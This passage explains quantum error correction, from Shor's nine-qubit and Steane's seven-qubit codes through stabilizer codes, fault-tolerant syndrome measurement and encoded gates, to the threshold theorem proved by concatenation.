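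Comparing the signs of two groups takes a slightly different measurement. Flipping all three qubits of a group leaves |000⟩ + |111⟩ unchanged but multiplies |000⟩ − |111⟩ by −1. Flipping all six qubits of two groups therefore multiplies the state by −1 only when their signs differ. An ancilla that starts in |+⟩ and controls the six flips can detect this factor, because the flips happen only in the part of the superposition where the ancilla is 1. If the signs differ, the ancilla changes to |−⟩, which a Hadamard gate followed by a measurement distinguishes from |+⟩.

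There are six comparisons within groups and two between groups. If one qubit suffers both a bit flip and a phase flip, the two sets of comparisons find them separately. Shor's patent on the scheme, *Method for reducing decoherence in quantum computer memory*, describes an equivalent procedure that runs the encoding gates backwards and then measures the eight spare qubits. His stated aim was "to measure the decoherence without measuring the state of the qubits".

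The code can repair any damage to one qubit in nine. If each decoheres independently with probability p, the chance that two or more do so is

1 − (1 + 8p)(1 − p)⁸ ≈ 36p²

where 36 is the number of pairs among nine qubits. Encoding is worthwhile if 36p² is smaller than p, so p must be below 1/36, or about 2.8 per cent.

Under Unruh's formula, a memory of 5,000 qubits, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of losing its phase, has about one chance in 70 billion of staying coherent. If each of the 5,000 is encoded in nine qubits with the same error rate, 36p² is 0.0009, and the whole memory survives about once in 90 attempts. This requires 45,000 physical qubits and a correction procedure that never fails.

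### How small errors become whole flips

So far the errors have been complete flips, but Landauer's objection concerned small ones. Suppose that a badly tuned pulse rotates the first qubit of the three-qubit code by 0.1 radian, where a rotation of π radians would be a full bit flip. The state becomes

cos(0.05)(a|000⟩ + b|111⟩) − i sin(0.05)(a|100⟩ + b|011⟩)

The first bracket is the undamaged state, and the second is the state after the first qubit has flipped completely. The two states have different syndromes, so measuring the syndrome forces the qubits into one of them. With probability cos²(0.05), about 0.9975, the comparisons show no disagreement, and the state is now exactly a|000⟩ + b|111⟩, with the small rotation gone. With probability sin²(0.05), about 0.0025, they show that the first qubit differs, and the state is exactly a|100⟩ + b|011⟩. The error is now a complete flip, which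 the operator can reverse.

Frequent checks also stop errors in a constant direction from adding up. If the faulty pulse acts 31 times without correction, the total rotation is 3.1 radians and the qubit has almost completely flipped. If the operator measures the syndrome after every pulse, the chance that any of the 31 measurements finds a flip is about 7 per cent, and the operator can reverse each flip found. When all three qubits rotate by 0.1 radian at once, the code fails only if two or more of them flip, which has a probability of about 0.00002 per round.

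Decoherence breaks up in the same way. In the earlier example of a stray particle, the particle and the qubit ended in the state a|0⟩|E₀⟩ + b|1⟩|E₁⟩. The same state can also be written as

½(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(|E₀⟩ + |E₁⟩) + ½(a|0⟩ − b|1⟩)(|E₀⟩ − |E₁⟩)

The first term contains the original qubit and the second contains the qubit after a phase flip. If the code detects phase flips, measuring the syndrome selects one of these terms. After any necessary correction, the qubit is back in its original state and is no longer entangled with the particle.

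The possible changes to a single qubit form a continuum, but Preskill shows that each one, including any entanglement with the qubit's surroundings, is a combination of four cases: no error, a bit flip, a phase flip, or both flips together. So a code that can correct the two flips and their combination on any one qubit can correct anything that happens to that qubit. *Decoherence and Quantum Error Correction for Quantum Computing and Communications* (2022) sets out the general rule that a code able to correct a finite list of errors can correct every linear combination of them.

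This is the restoration that Landauer thought quantum computers lacked. His argument that restoration produces heat still applies, because the ancillas hold a record of the errors and resetting them for the next round gives off heat. But that record contains nothing about a and b, so it can leave the computer without harming the data. Landauer had assumed that whatever restores a signal must act on the signal's value. DiVincenzo and Loss (1997), in *Quantum Information is Physical*, an essay written in his honour, concluded that he was wrong about this. They called the process "essentially digital" because its measurements have yes-or-no results and its corrections come from a fixed list, even though the states it protects vary continuously.

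### Steane's seven-qubit code

Shor's code relies on repetition, which is a wasteful way to protect data. Ordinary computers had long used better codes, and one of the simplest is the Hamming code, which stores four bits in seven. A string of seven bits is valid if it has an even number of 1s in each of these groups of positions:

- 4, 5, 6 and 7
- 2, 3, 6 and 7
- 1, 3, 5 and 7

The string 0001111 is valid. If its fifth bit flips, it becomes 0001011, which has three 1s in the first group, two in the second and one in the third. Writing 1 for odd and 0 for even gives 101, which is binary for 5, the position of the flipped bit. The same method works for every valid string and a flip in any position, so the checks locate the error without revealing which string was stored.

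In *Multiple Particle Interference and Quantum Error Correction* (1996), the Oxford physicist Andrew Steane turned the Hamming code into a quantum code, as Shor did independently. Half of the code's 16 valid strings have an even number of 1s, and the other half have an odd number. The encoded 0 is an equal superposition of the even strings, and the encoded 1 is an equal superposition of the odd ones. The three Hamming checks, made with ancillas, find a bit flip on any of the seven qubits.

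The same checks also find phase flips. Applying a Hadamard gate to each of the seven qubits turns each encoded state into another superposition of valid Hamming strings and turns any phase flip into a bit flip. So the computer makes the three checks, applies the Hadamard gates, makes the checks again and undoes the gates. The six results locate a bit flip on one qubit and a phase flip on the same qubit or another.

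The code fails when two qubits flip. Flips of qubits 1 and 2 give the syndrome 011, the same syndrome as a flip of qubit 3 alone. If the operator then flips qubit 3, the first three qubits have all been flipped. The string 1110000 is a valid string with an odd number of 1s, so these three flips exchange the encoded 0 and 1, and every check comes out even. The code distance is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change one encoded state into another undetected, which for this code is three. Correcting any t errors requires a distance of at least 2t + 1.

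Robert Calderbank and Shor generalised the construction, as did Steane, and such codes are now called CSS codes after the three. A CSS code uses one ordinary code to check for bit flips and another to check for phase flips. Measuring one check must not disturb the result of another, and it won't if every bit-flip check shares an even number of qubits with every phase-flip check. In Steane's code, a bit-flip check and a phase-flip check share four qubits if they use the same group and two if they use different groups. Ordinary coding theory could supply many suitable pairs of codes, including some that correct many errors in one block.

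### The five-qubit code and stabilizers

Researchers at Los Alamos and IBM then used a computer to search for smaller codes and found one with five qubits. In *Perfect Quantum Error Correction Code*, Laflamme, Miquel and colleagues called it "a truly quantum code" because it does not come from an ordinary linear code. It is easiest to describe as one of the stabilizer codes, a family that includes all the codes above.

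Let X stand for a bit flip, Z for a phase flip and I for leaving a qubit alone. A string of these letters describes an operation on several qubits. In the three-qubit code, ZZI applies phase flips to the first two qubits. It leaves |000⟩ unchanged, and it does the same to |111⟩ because the two minus signs cancel. It reverses the sign of |100⟩ and |011⟩, in which the first two qubits differ. Comparing the first two qubits is therefore the same as measuring whether ZZI changes the sign of the state. A stabilizer code consists of all the states that a chosen set of such operations leaves unchanged.

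Applying X and then Z to a single qubit gives the opposite sign to applying Z and then X. The order does not matter when X and Z act on different qubits. Whether a check detects an error therefore depends on the number of qubits on which one has X and the other has Z. The check gives 1 if that number is odd and 0 if it is even.

The five-qubit code has four checks:

XZZXI, IXZZX, XIXZZ, ZXIXZ

Suppose the third qubit has a bit flip, the operation IIXII. The first two checks have Z in the third position, so both give 1. The third check has X there and the fourth has I, so both give 0, and the syndrome is 1100. If the third qubit had a phase flip instead, only the third check would give 1, and the syndrome would be 0010. A bit flip and a phase flip together change a check's result when exactly one of them would change it alone, so their syndrome is 1110.

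| Qubit | Bit flip | Phase flip | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0001 | 1010 | 1011 |
| 2 | 1000 | 0101 | 1101 |
| 3 | 1100 | 0010 | 1110 |
| 4 | 0110 | 1001 | 1111 |
| 5 | 0011 | 0100 | 0111 |

In the five-qubit code, the 15 possible single-qubit errors each give a different syndrome. Together with 0000 for no error, they use all 16 possible syndromes. *Handbook of Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) lists the code as the smallest stabilizer code that corrects any single-qubit error. Its checks mix X and Z, so it is not a CSS code. Preskill preferred Steane's larger code for computing because gates on data encoded in five qubits are much more complicated.

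### When correction is possible

Knill and Laflamme, in *A Theory of Quantum Error-Correcting Codes* (1996), worked out exactly when a code can correct a given set of errors. Call the errors E₁, E₂ and so on, counting "no error" as one of them. Perfect correction is possible if and only if, for every pair of errors,

⟨0_L|Eᵢ†Eⱼ|1_L⟩ = 0
⟨0_L|Eᵢ†Eⱼ|0_L⟩ = ⟨1_L|Eᵢ†Eⱼ|1_L⟩

Each expression is an overlap, a number that measures how alike two damaged states are. In the first line, one state is the encoded 0 after error i and the other is the encoded 1 after error j. An overlap of zero means that a measurement can always tell them apart, so no damaged 0 can be mistaken for a damaged 1. The second line requires any two errors to have the same overlap whether they act on the encoded 0 or the encoded 1. Textbooks often combine the two lines, as *On the Fourier Transform Approach to Quantum Error Control*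 (2012) does:

P Eᵢ†Eⱼ P = αᵢⱼ P

Here P is the projection onto the encoded states, and αᵢⱼ is a number that depends on the two errors but not on the data.

The second requirement is that the surroundings hold no record of the encoded data. When noise acts on a code, each error goes with some state of the surroundings, and the numbers αᵢⱼ determine the final state of the surroundings. If those numbers are the same for all encoded states, the surroundings end up in the same state whatever the code held, so examining them would reveal nothing about the data. If the numbers differ, the surroundings hold some record of the data, and no later operation on the qubits alone can fully undo the damage.

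The three-qubit code fails this test for phase flips. A phase flip on the first qubit leaves |000⟩ unchanged, so the overlap between "no error" and "phase flip" is 1. It turns |111⟩ into −|111⟩, so the overlap for that state is −1. A particle that bounced off any one of the qubits could carry away the value of the stored bit. DiVincenzo and Loss describe the opposite failure in the phase-flip code. Measuring one qubit in that code need not distinguish one pair of encoded states, but it can distinguish their sum from their difference. A good code must prevent any interaction with a single qubit from revealing such distinctions, as the nine-, seven- and five-qubit codes do.

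The condition allows some errors to share a syndrome. In Shor's code, phase flips on two qubits of the same group have the same effect, so the same correction repairs both. When the condition holds, the proof also shows how to correct the errors, by measuring a syndrome and then applying a suitable operation.

The condition also explains why four qubits are too few. If a code corrects an error on any one qubit, the condition must hold when Eᵢ acts on one qubit and Eⱼ on another. Their product then acts on two qubits, so no two qubits together reveal anything about the data. Any two qubits could therefore be taken away, and the rest would still be enough to recover the original state. If there were only four qubits, the two taken away would also be enough. Each pair would then yield a copy of an unknown state, which the no-cloning theorem forbids, so a code that corrects any single-qubit error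 needs at least five qubits.

### What the codes left unsolved

Shor's 1995 scheme protected a quantum memory under certain assumptions. He called one of them, that errors are independent, "crucial". If a single event can damage two qubits in the same block, encoding cannot bring the failure rate much below the probability of that event, however rare separate errors are. Shor thought independence was a reasonable approximation in many cases. Classical codes work well because errors in bits that are far enough apart are nearly independent, but he did not know whether something similar would hold for qubits.

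The calculation also assumed that the correction itself was perfect. Shor acknowledged that real machinery would add a small error every time it checked the data, even when nothing was wrong. The data therefore had to be checked often enough to keep decoherence from building up, but not so often that the checks added unnecessary errors. By late 1996, theorists knew of codes that could preserve stored data with error rates of up to about 19 per cent per qubit, but Preskill called that figure "quite misleading" because it assumed flawless encoding and recovery. The codes alone still did not answer Haroche and Raimond's objection that the extra operations would bring extra errors.

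Barenco and colleagues argued that correction could help even if it was less accurate than the thing it corrected. For example, a clock that drifts by a second a day will be about an hour wrong after ten years, but if someone resets it every day to within a minute, it will never be more than about a minute wrong. But they believed that every quantum correction scheme proposed up to then, including Shor's, would need exponentially growing resources for large enough computations.

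Shor (1996) noted in *Fault-tolerant quantum computation* that the earlier codes were known to protect data only in storage and transmission, not during computation. Decoding a qubit before each gate and encoding it again afterwards would leave it unprotected during the gate, when it was most at risk. Applying gates directly to the encoded data raised Landauer's question again of how a code could catch an inaccurate gate.

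## Computing with faulty components

Correcting errors takes many gates, and these are as imperfect as the gates in the rest of the computer. Measuring the seven-qubit code's six checks once takes 24 controlled-NOT gates. In his 1996 paper on fault tolerance, Shor showed how to arrange both these gates and those of the computation so that a single fault never does more damage than the code can repair.

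### How one error becomes several

A controlled-NOT gate copies a bit flip on its first qubit, the control, to its second, the target. *Quantum Error Correction for Beginners* (2009) gives an example in which three of these gates spread one bit flip across four qubits. If all four are in the same block, the group of physical qubits that holds one logical qubit, a code that corrects only one error cannot correct the errors. In a staggered version of the circuit, the same flip leaves at most one error in each block.

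Phase flips travel the other way, from target to control. Suppose the target should be in the state |+⟩ but a phase flip has turned it into |−⟩. Flipping |−⟩ multiplies it by −1, so the gate does this:

|0⟩|−⟩ → |0⟩|−⟩
|1⟩|−⟩ → −|1⟩|−⟩

A control qubit in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ becomes a|0⟩ − b|1⟩, which is a phase flip. This backward effect, from target to control, does not occur in ordinary circuits, and it makes the obvious way of reading a syndrome dangerous.

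The first check of the seven-qubit code tests whether qubits 4, 5, 6 and 7 contain an even number of 1s. The obvious method, as in the three-qubit code, is to apply a controlled-NOT gate from each of these qubits in turn to a single ancilla. If a phase flip occurs on the ancilla after the second gate, the two remaining gates spread it to qubits 6 and 7. Measuring the ancilla does not reveal this error, because a phase flip does not change whether the result is 0 or 1.

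The data block now has two phase flips, which give the same syndrome as a single phase flip on qubit 1. When the operator reverses the phase of qubit 1, the three flips together amount to a phase flip of the logical qubit, so one fault in the apparatus has ruined the data.

Each of the six checks has a vulnerable moment like this halfway through. If a phase flip hits the ancilla at that moment with probability ε, a round of checks ruins the data with probability about 6ε, or 0.6 per cent for ε = 0.001. In a 1997 chapter with the same title as Shor's paper, Preskill warned that careless recovery of this kind can leave the data worse off than if no code were used. To benefit from the code, a designer has to find and eliminate every way a single fault can spoil a block.

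In his 1997 thesis, *Stabilizer Codes and Quantum Error Correction*, Daniel Gottesman defined a fault-tolerant operation as one in which a single fault introduces at most one error per block. An operation may leave errors in several blocks, because each block can correct its own. For codes that correct more than one error, the definition can be looser, as long as a single fault never causes more errors in a block than the code can correct. Suppose each component of a fault-tolerant circuit fails with probability ε. If the code corrects one error, the data are lost only if two separate faults occur, so the probability of failure is proportional to ε² instead of ε.

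### Reading the syndrome safely

The operator can stop a phase flip from spreading through a shared ancilla by using four ancillas for the check, one for each data qubit. Each ancilla is then the target of only one gate. The syndrome bit is 0 if the number of 1s among the four ancillas is even and 1 if it is odd.

But if the four ancillas all start in |0⟩, measuring them amounts to measuring qubits 4 to 7. Preskill gives the example where all four measurements give 0. The encoded 0, which was a superposition of eight strings, becomes |0000000⟩, and the encoded 1 becomes |1110000⟩, leaving neither with any protection against phase flips.

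Shor's solution was to start the four ancillas in an equal superposition of all strings with an even number of 1s:

(|0000⟩ + |0011⟩ + |0101⟩ + |0110⟩ + |1001⟩ + |1010⟩ + |1100⟩ + |1111⟩)/√8

If the four data qubits contain an even number of 1s, the controlled-NOT gates only rearrange the ancilla's eight even strings, and its state stays the same. If the number is odd, the gates turn the state into an equal superposition of the eight odd strings. In either case, the operator measures a random string that reveals only whether the number of 1s is even or odd, which is the syndrome bit. Preskill summed this up as "Copy the errors, not the data."

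This ancilla state is itself hard to make. The operator first prepares what Shor called a cat state, after Schrödinger's cat, and then applies a Hadamard gate to each of its qubits:

(|0000⟩ + |1111⟩)/√2

One faulty gate during preparation can produce (|0011⟩ + |1100⟩)/√2 instead, which has two bit flips. The Hadamard gates turn these into two phase flips, which spread to the data during the check. So the operator tests the cat state before using it. Whenever a single bad gate causes two bit flips in this four-qubit state, the first and fourth qubits differ, and the operator can detect this by comparing them using one more ancilla. The operator discards any state that fails the test and prepares another, which doesn't harm the data because the cat state has not yet interacted with it.

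The test does not detect a wrong sign between |0000⟩ and |1111⟩. That error does not damage the data directly, but it produces a false syndrome, and acting on a false syndrome adds an error to a block that may already have one. To avoid this, the operator takes a second reading if the first shows an error, and makes the correction only if the two agree. If they disagree, the operator can safely wait for the next round, since a real error will probably show up then. If the first reading shows no error, the operator does nothing.

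With all these precautions, at least two independent faults are needed to ruin a block. Reading the six checks once uses 24 ancilla qubits instead of six, not counting those that test the cat states. Steane later found a method that needs only 14 ancillas and 14 controlled-NOT gates for the checks, although its ancilla states are harder to prepare.

### Gates on encoded data

A computer must also process its data, so Shor looked for gates that act on the encoded state without decoding it.

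Some logical gates are simple to perform in the seven-qubit code. For a controlled-NOT gate between two logical qubits, the computer applies a physical controlled-NOT gate from each qubit of the control block to the corresponding qubit of the target block. These seven gates add the control's string to the target's, position by position, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. The sum of two Hamming strings is always a Hamming string, so the result is still valid. The encoded 0 consists of Hamming strings with an even number of 1s, and the encoded 1 of those with an odd number. Adding an even string leaves the target even or odd as it was, and adding an odd string switches it, so the logical target flips exactly when the logical control is 1.

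Gates of this kind are called transversal. Eastin and Knill (2008), in *Restrictions on Transversal Encoded Quantum Gate Sets*, define them as gates that never couple two qubits in the same block. A qubit may interact only with its counterparts in other blocks. If the third qubit of one block has an error, the controlled-NOT gate may pass it to the third qubit of the other block, but each block then has only one error, which the code can correct. A faulty physical gate likewise damages at most one qubit per block.

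The Hadamard, NOT and phase gates are also transversal in this code. The phase gate multiplies |1⟩ by i, the square root of −1. To apply it to the encoded qubit, the computer applies the inverse gate to each physical qubit. Every string in the encoded 1 has three or seven 1s, so seven ordinary phase gates would multiply the encoded 1 by i³ or i⁷, both of which equal −i.

These gates, however, generate only a limited set of operations called the Clifford group. Shor notes that an ordinary computer can simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates. A quantum computer restricted to them would therefore have no advantage.

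Eastin and Knill proved that if a code can detect any error on a single qubit, its transversal gates cannot be combined to approximate every possible operation, so they are not universal. A continuous family of transversal gates would have to include gates that do almost nothing, and such a gate is a sum of tiny changes to individual qubits. The code detects these changes as errors, so a gate that keeps the data in the code cannot use them to alter the logical state. The transversal gates that do alter it are therefore isolated from one another, and there are only finitely many.

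Eastin and Knill remarked that the most interesting thing about an impossibility proof may be how to get around it. Their own proof covers only gates that act without measurement, and Shor had found a way to use measurement twelve years earlier.

### The Toffoli gate

The Toffoli gate flips the third of three qubits only if the first two are both 1. Adding it to the Clifford gates makes the set universal. Shor's method puts the difficult part of the Toffoli gate into an ancilla state that the computer prepares and checks in advance.

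His first attempt was a different gate, a rotation by 120 degrees. With the right ancilla state, Clifford gates and a measurement would rotate the data by 120 degrees, but in a random direction. That would have been acceptable, because two clockwise turns of 120 degrees equal one anticlockwise turn, so the computer could repeat the procedure until the total was right, which takes two tries on average. But Shor could not see how to prepare the ancilla state reliably, so he turned to the Toffoli gate, which needs this state:

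|A⟩ = ½(|000⟩ + |010⟩ + |100⟩ + |111⟩)

Each digit here stands for a whole encoded block. If the first two blocks have the values a and b, the third has the value ab, which is 1 only when both are 1. Let x and y be the values of the first two data blocks. The procedure begins as follows, again with 1 + 1 counting as 0:

1. Transversal controlled-NOT gates add a to the first data block and b to the second, which then hold x + a and y + b.
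2. The computer measures both data blocks. Since a and b are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the results are random and reveal nothing about x and y.
3. If both results are 0, then a = x and b = y, so the three ancilla blocks now hold x, y and xy.
4. If the first result is 1 and the second is 0, the ancilla blocks hold x + 1, y and xy + y. A NOT gate on the first block and a controlled-NOT gate from the second to the third turn these into x, y and xy. The other two results need similar repairs.

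Finally, the computer adds the third data value, z, to the third ancilla block, which then holds xy + z, the output of a Toffoli gate. It applies a Hadamard gate to the old block that held z and measures it, which removes that block. For one result of that measurement, the computer must also correct signs. The ancilla blocks now hold the data. Every gate in the procedure is transversal, and the same steps work on each term if x, y and z are in a superposition.

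To prepare |A⟩, the computer applies Hadamard gates to three encoded 0s, which gives an equal superposition of |A⟩ and the same state with its third value flipped. It then uses a checked cat state to measure which of the two it has, and repeats the measurement to be sure of the result. If it has the flipped state, it applies a NOT gate to the third block to get |A⟩.

### Why the gates must form a finite set

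Quantum algorithms need rotations by many different angles, but Shor's method supplies only a few gates. The Solovay–Kitaev theorem shows that these gates are enough, because short sequences from a suitable finite set can approximate any gate. According to Dawson and Nielsen's *The Solovay-Kitaev Algorithm*, the number of gates needed for an accuracy of δ grows as the 3.97th power of log(1/δ), so improving the accuracy from one part in a thousand to one part in a million makes the sequence about 16 times longer.

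The list has to be finite for the same reason that digital circuits recognise only two voltages. If a computer could apply fault-tolerant rotations by every angle, a rotation by slightly the wrong angle would be a legitimate gate, and nothing could identify it as an error. Landauer had raised this problem when he asked how a code could identify the gate the programmer wanted. With a finite list, even the closest legitimate gates are far apart, and a small inaccuracy in the physical gates shows up as errors on individual qubits.

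Suppose the computer applies a logical Hadamard gate with seven physical gates, each of which also rotates its qubit by an unwanted 0.1 radian towards a bit flip. As with the badly tuned pulse earlier, measuring the syndrome turns each small rotation into either a whole flip or none. Correction repairs a single flip, so if correction works perfectly, the logical gate fails with probability at most about 0.0004, compared with up to 0.0025 for a single unprotected qubit.

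### How long Shor's computer could run

The seven-qubit code cannot support very long computations, because two faults will eventually occur in the same block. Shor therefore used a family of larger codes, in which a code that corrects t errors needs blocks of about t² qubits. Reading the syndrome once takes about t³ gates, and the computer reads it about t times to be sure of the result, so a full correction takes about t⁴ gates. In his model, each gate either works perfectly or fails with a fixed probability, and idle qubits do not develop errors.

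Larger codes correct more errors but take longer to check, so more errors build up in the meantime. By Preskill's estimate, when t is large, a block fails with a probability of roughly

(t⁴ε)ᵗ

With ε = 10⁻⁴, a code that corrects four errors fails about four times in ten million. A code that corrects seven fails about once in 20,000, and at t = 10 the formula gives 1, so the code is useless. The best choice of t is about ε^(−1/4)/e, where e ≈ 2.718, and it limits the computation to about

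exp(c·ε^(−1/4))

gates, with c = 4/e, or about 1.47. Shor gives the same formula without a value for c. Preskill's value ignores constant factors, so these figures only illustrate how the limit grows:

| Error rate ε | Gates without correction (1/ε) | Gates with Shor's scheme (c = 1.47) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 | about 100 |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | about 4,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | about 2.5 million |
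| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | about 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | about 2 × 10²⁰ |

At an error rate of 1 per cent, correction gains almost nothing, but at one in a million it extends the computation by a factor of more than 10¹⁴. *Quantum error correction and fault tolerance* (Spencer, Jain and colleagues, 2026) puts the error rates of current devices between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000.

Shor's result removed the requirement that a computation of N steps needs an accuracy of one part in N. With his scheme, the error rate only has to fall as 1/(log N)⁴. On the same illustrative figures, a computation of a billion gates needs an error rate of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, and one of a trillion gates needs about 8 × 10⁻⁶. A computation a thousand times longer therefore needs an error rate about three times lower, whereas without error correction it would need one a thousand times lower. The size of the circuit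 grows only by a power of log N, rather than exponentially as Barenco and colleagues had feared.

Any given error rate still limited how long a computation could run, and running a longer one required better hardware. Shor recalls that he had wanted to prove the stronger result that a computation could run for any length of time if the error rate was below some fixed value.

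## The threshold theorem

In 1996 three groups independently obtained the result that Shor had wanted: Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or in Jerusalem; Emanuel Knill, Raymond Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek at Los Alamos; and Alexei Kitaev in Moscow. Each group combined fault-tolerant circuits with concatenation, which means encoding the qubits of a code again, level upon level. According to Preskill, Shor's paper on fault-tolerant circuits appeared in May, and in August Knill and Laflamme showed that a computer can store an unknown quantum state indefinitely if the error rate is below a certain value. Preskill and his colleagues soon saw that the two ideas together gave a threshold for computation as well.

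### Statement of the theorem

A fault can occur at any gate, or at any qubit that sits idle for a time step. Suppose a circuit has v such places and each has a fault independently with probability p. Aharonov and Ben-Or proved the following theorem for this case in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate*.

There is a constant p_th > 0 with this property. Take any error rate p below p_th, any circuit with v places where a fault can occur, and any ε > 0. Then there is a second circuit which, built from parts with error rate p, gives the same output as a perfect copy of the first, except with probability at most ε. The second circuit needs more qubits, gates and time steps than the first by a factor of at most

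C(log(v/ε))ᵃ

Here a and C are constants that do not depend on the length of the computation, although C grows as p approaches p_th.

Shor's earlier scheme requires lower error rates for longer computations, whereas the threshold theorem requires only that the error rate be below a constant, p_th, however long the computation is. Hardware that meets this condition can run a million gates or a trillion, and only the size of the circuit changes. *Accuracy Threshold for Quantum Computation* (Knill, Laflamme and Zurek, 1996) likewise states that one constant error rate is good enough for every desired accuracy.

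The overhead grows slowly with the length of the computation because it depends on a logarithm. Squaring the length roughly doubles log(v/ε), which multiplies the factor above by about 2ᵃ.

The computation has to begin and end with ordinary, unencoded data, where a fault in a single qubit could spoil the answer. Aharonov and Ben-Or therefore supply several copies of each input bit, encode them inside the machine, and take a majority vote over several copies of each output bit. Knill and colleagues add that if the input is an unknown quantum state, some error in first encoding it is unavoidable.

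### Derivation by concatenation

Start with the seven-qubit code and fault-tolerant circuits for its gates. A logical gate, together with the error correction that goes with it, is a circuit with many places where a fault can occur. One fault does no lasting harm, so the logical gate fails only if there are at least two. Let c be the number of pairs of places where two faults can together ruin the result. The logical gate then fails with a probability of at most about

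p₁ = cp²

Encoding helps if cp² is smaller than p, which means that p must be below 1/c.

Now treat these logical gates as the components of a new computer and build the same fault-tolerant circuits from them. Each block at this second level contains seven logical qubits, or 49 physical ones. The argument about pairs of faults is unchanged, except that the components now fail with probability p₁:

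p₂ = cp₁² = c³p⁴

Repeating this for k levels gives

p_k = c^(2ᵏ − 1) × p^(2ᵏ) = p_th (p/p_th)^(2ᵏ)

with p_th = 1/c. The exponent doubles at every level, so once p is below p_th the error rate falls extremely fast.

For example, if c is 10,000, the threshold is 10⁻⁴. A circuit with about 140 places where a fault can occur has roughly 10,000 pairs of such places. The table shows what happens when the hardware's error rate is one tenth of the threshold, only 10 per cent below the threshold, or twice the threshold.

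| Levels | Physical qubits per logical qubit | p = 10⁻⁵ | p = 9 × 10⁻⁵ | p = 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 7 | 10⁻⁶ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 49 | 10⁻⁸ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻³ |
| 3 | 343 | 10⁻¹² | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.026 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | near-certain failure |

At twice the threshold, every extra level makes the computer less reliable, because the added components cause more failures than the code prevents. At 10 per cent below the threshold, concatenation works, but bringing the error rate under 10⁻¹² takes eight levels, or nearly six million physical qubits for each logical one. Hardware with an error rate of 10⁻⁵ needs only 343 physical qubits per logical qubit to do the same.

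Haroche and Raimond's example of factoring a 400-bit number had about 4 × 10¹¹ opportunities for failure. With p = 10⁻⁵ and no correction, a run would have about four million errors. With three levels of encoding, the expected number is 0.4, so about two runs in three have no errors, which is good enough for factoring. With four levels, the expected number is 4 × 10⁻⁹.

Their four-bit example used five qubits per bit. At the same ratio, a 400-bit number needs 2,000 logical qubits, which would take about 690,000 physical qubits at three levels and 4.8 million at four, not counting ancillas.

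Concatenation avoids the limit that slow checks put on Shor's larger codes. Checking a large block in a concatenated code also takes a long time, but the computer corrects the small blocks inside it many times in the meantime. Aharonov and Ben-Or explain that the lowest levels are corrected most often, which they need because small blocks go wrong fastest.

The formula for p_k also shows where the logarithm in the theorem comes from. To run n gates with a total failure probability of ε, each gate must fail with probability at most ε/n, which requires

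2ᵏ ≥ log(np_th/ε) / log(p_th/p)

The number of qubits grows by a factor of 7ᵏ, or about (2ᵏ)²·⁸¹, so the number of physical qubits per logical qubit grows roughly as (log n)²·⁸¹, again without counting ancillas.

### What the proofs had to show

The calculation assumes that a failed logical gate at one level behaves like a faulty component at the next, which is not guaranteed. The circuits at the second level are designed to handle encoded 0s and 1s, and a badly damaged block might be in a state that is neither of these nor any combination of them. In their 1996 paper *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error*, Aharonov and Ben-Or therefore required the correction procedure to turn any state into a valid encoded state, even if it is the wrong one. The next level can then treat the result as an ordinary error on one of its qubits. They also required every fault-tolerant circuit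 to use only gates that have fault-tolerant circuits themselves, because otherwise they could not repeat the construction at the next level.

A second difficulty is that the number of errors alone does not determine whether a concatenated block survives. In a two-level block of 49 qubits, four errors can ruin the block if two fall in one group of seven and two in another, because both groups then fail. Yet the block can survive 13 errors if seven of them fill a single group and each of the other six groups has one. The six groups correct their own errors, and the second level repairs the failed group.

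Aharonov and Ben-Or dealt with this by defining acceptable damage level by level. A block at the lowest level is acceptable if the code can correct the number of errors in it. A block at a higher level is acceptable if at most that many of the blocks inside it are unacceptable. They called such a set of errors sparse and gave a matching definition for the faults that occur during a run.

Their proof then has two parts. The first shows that faults are very likely to be sparse when p is below the threshold. As in the calculation above, the chance of a bad set of faults shrinks at every level. The second, harder part shows that sparse faults leave only sparse errors in the data, so the final majority vote gives the right answer. They proved this by induction on the number of levels, extending earlier work by Boris Tsirelson and Péter Gács on reliable computation with non-quantum components.

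Two faults in different steps can also do damage together. Suppose a fault late in one step leaves a single error in a block, and a fault early in the next step adds another before the correction circuit has run. Each step had only one fault, but the block now has two errors, more than the seven-qubit code can correct. Aharonov and Ben-Or avoided this problem in the main theorem of their 1996 paper by using codes that correct at least two errors. They added in a remark that a similar result holds for codes that correct one, if each computing step and its correction count as a single unit. In *Quantum accuracy threshold for concatenated distance-3 codes* (2005), Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill gave a new proof that covers codes correcting only one error. They group each gate with the corrections both before and after it, so that neighbouring groups overlap and every dangerous pair of faults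 is counted.

### How the three groups' results differed

Aharonov and Ben-Or wanted to show that a quantum computer can be made reliable entirely from noisy quantum parts. Shor had used measurements and an ordinary computer, both assumed perfect, to identify errors. Aharonov and Ben-Or replaced these with noisy quantum gates. In 1996 they proved the theorem for random faults. Their later paper gives the complete proof and extends the theorem to small systematic inaccuracies and to correlations that decay exponentially in space and time. It also covers a computer whose qubits sit in a line and interact only with their neighbours, although the threshold is then lower.

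They proved that a positive threshold exists, but their figure of about 10⁻⁶ was an estimate. They found it quite complicated to count exactly the places where faults can occur in their circuits. The estimate also assumes that measurements and classical computation are reliable, which the theorem does not require.

The theorem requires a computer that can act on many qubits at once, because idle qubits decay. The computer must also be able to bring in fresh qubits throughout the computation, because correction moves disorder from the data into the ancillas. If every qubit had to be present from the start, the computer would run out of clean ones. Aharonov and Ben-Or note that reliable computation would then need an exponentially larger circuit.

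In a 1996 paper, the Los Alamos group presented its theorem as work in progress, with an outline of the formal analysis. The group estimated a threshold of around 10⁻⁶ with what it called a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It counted about eight million pairs of places where faults could occur, which strictly gives a threshold nearer 10⁻⁷.

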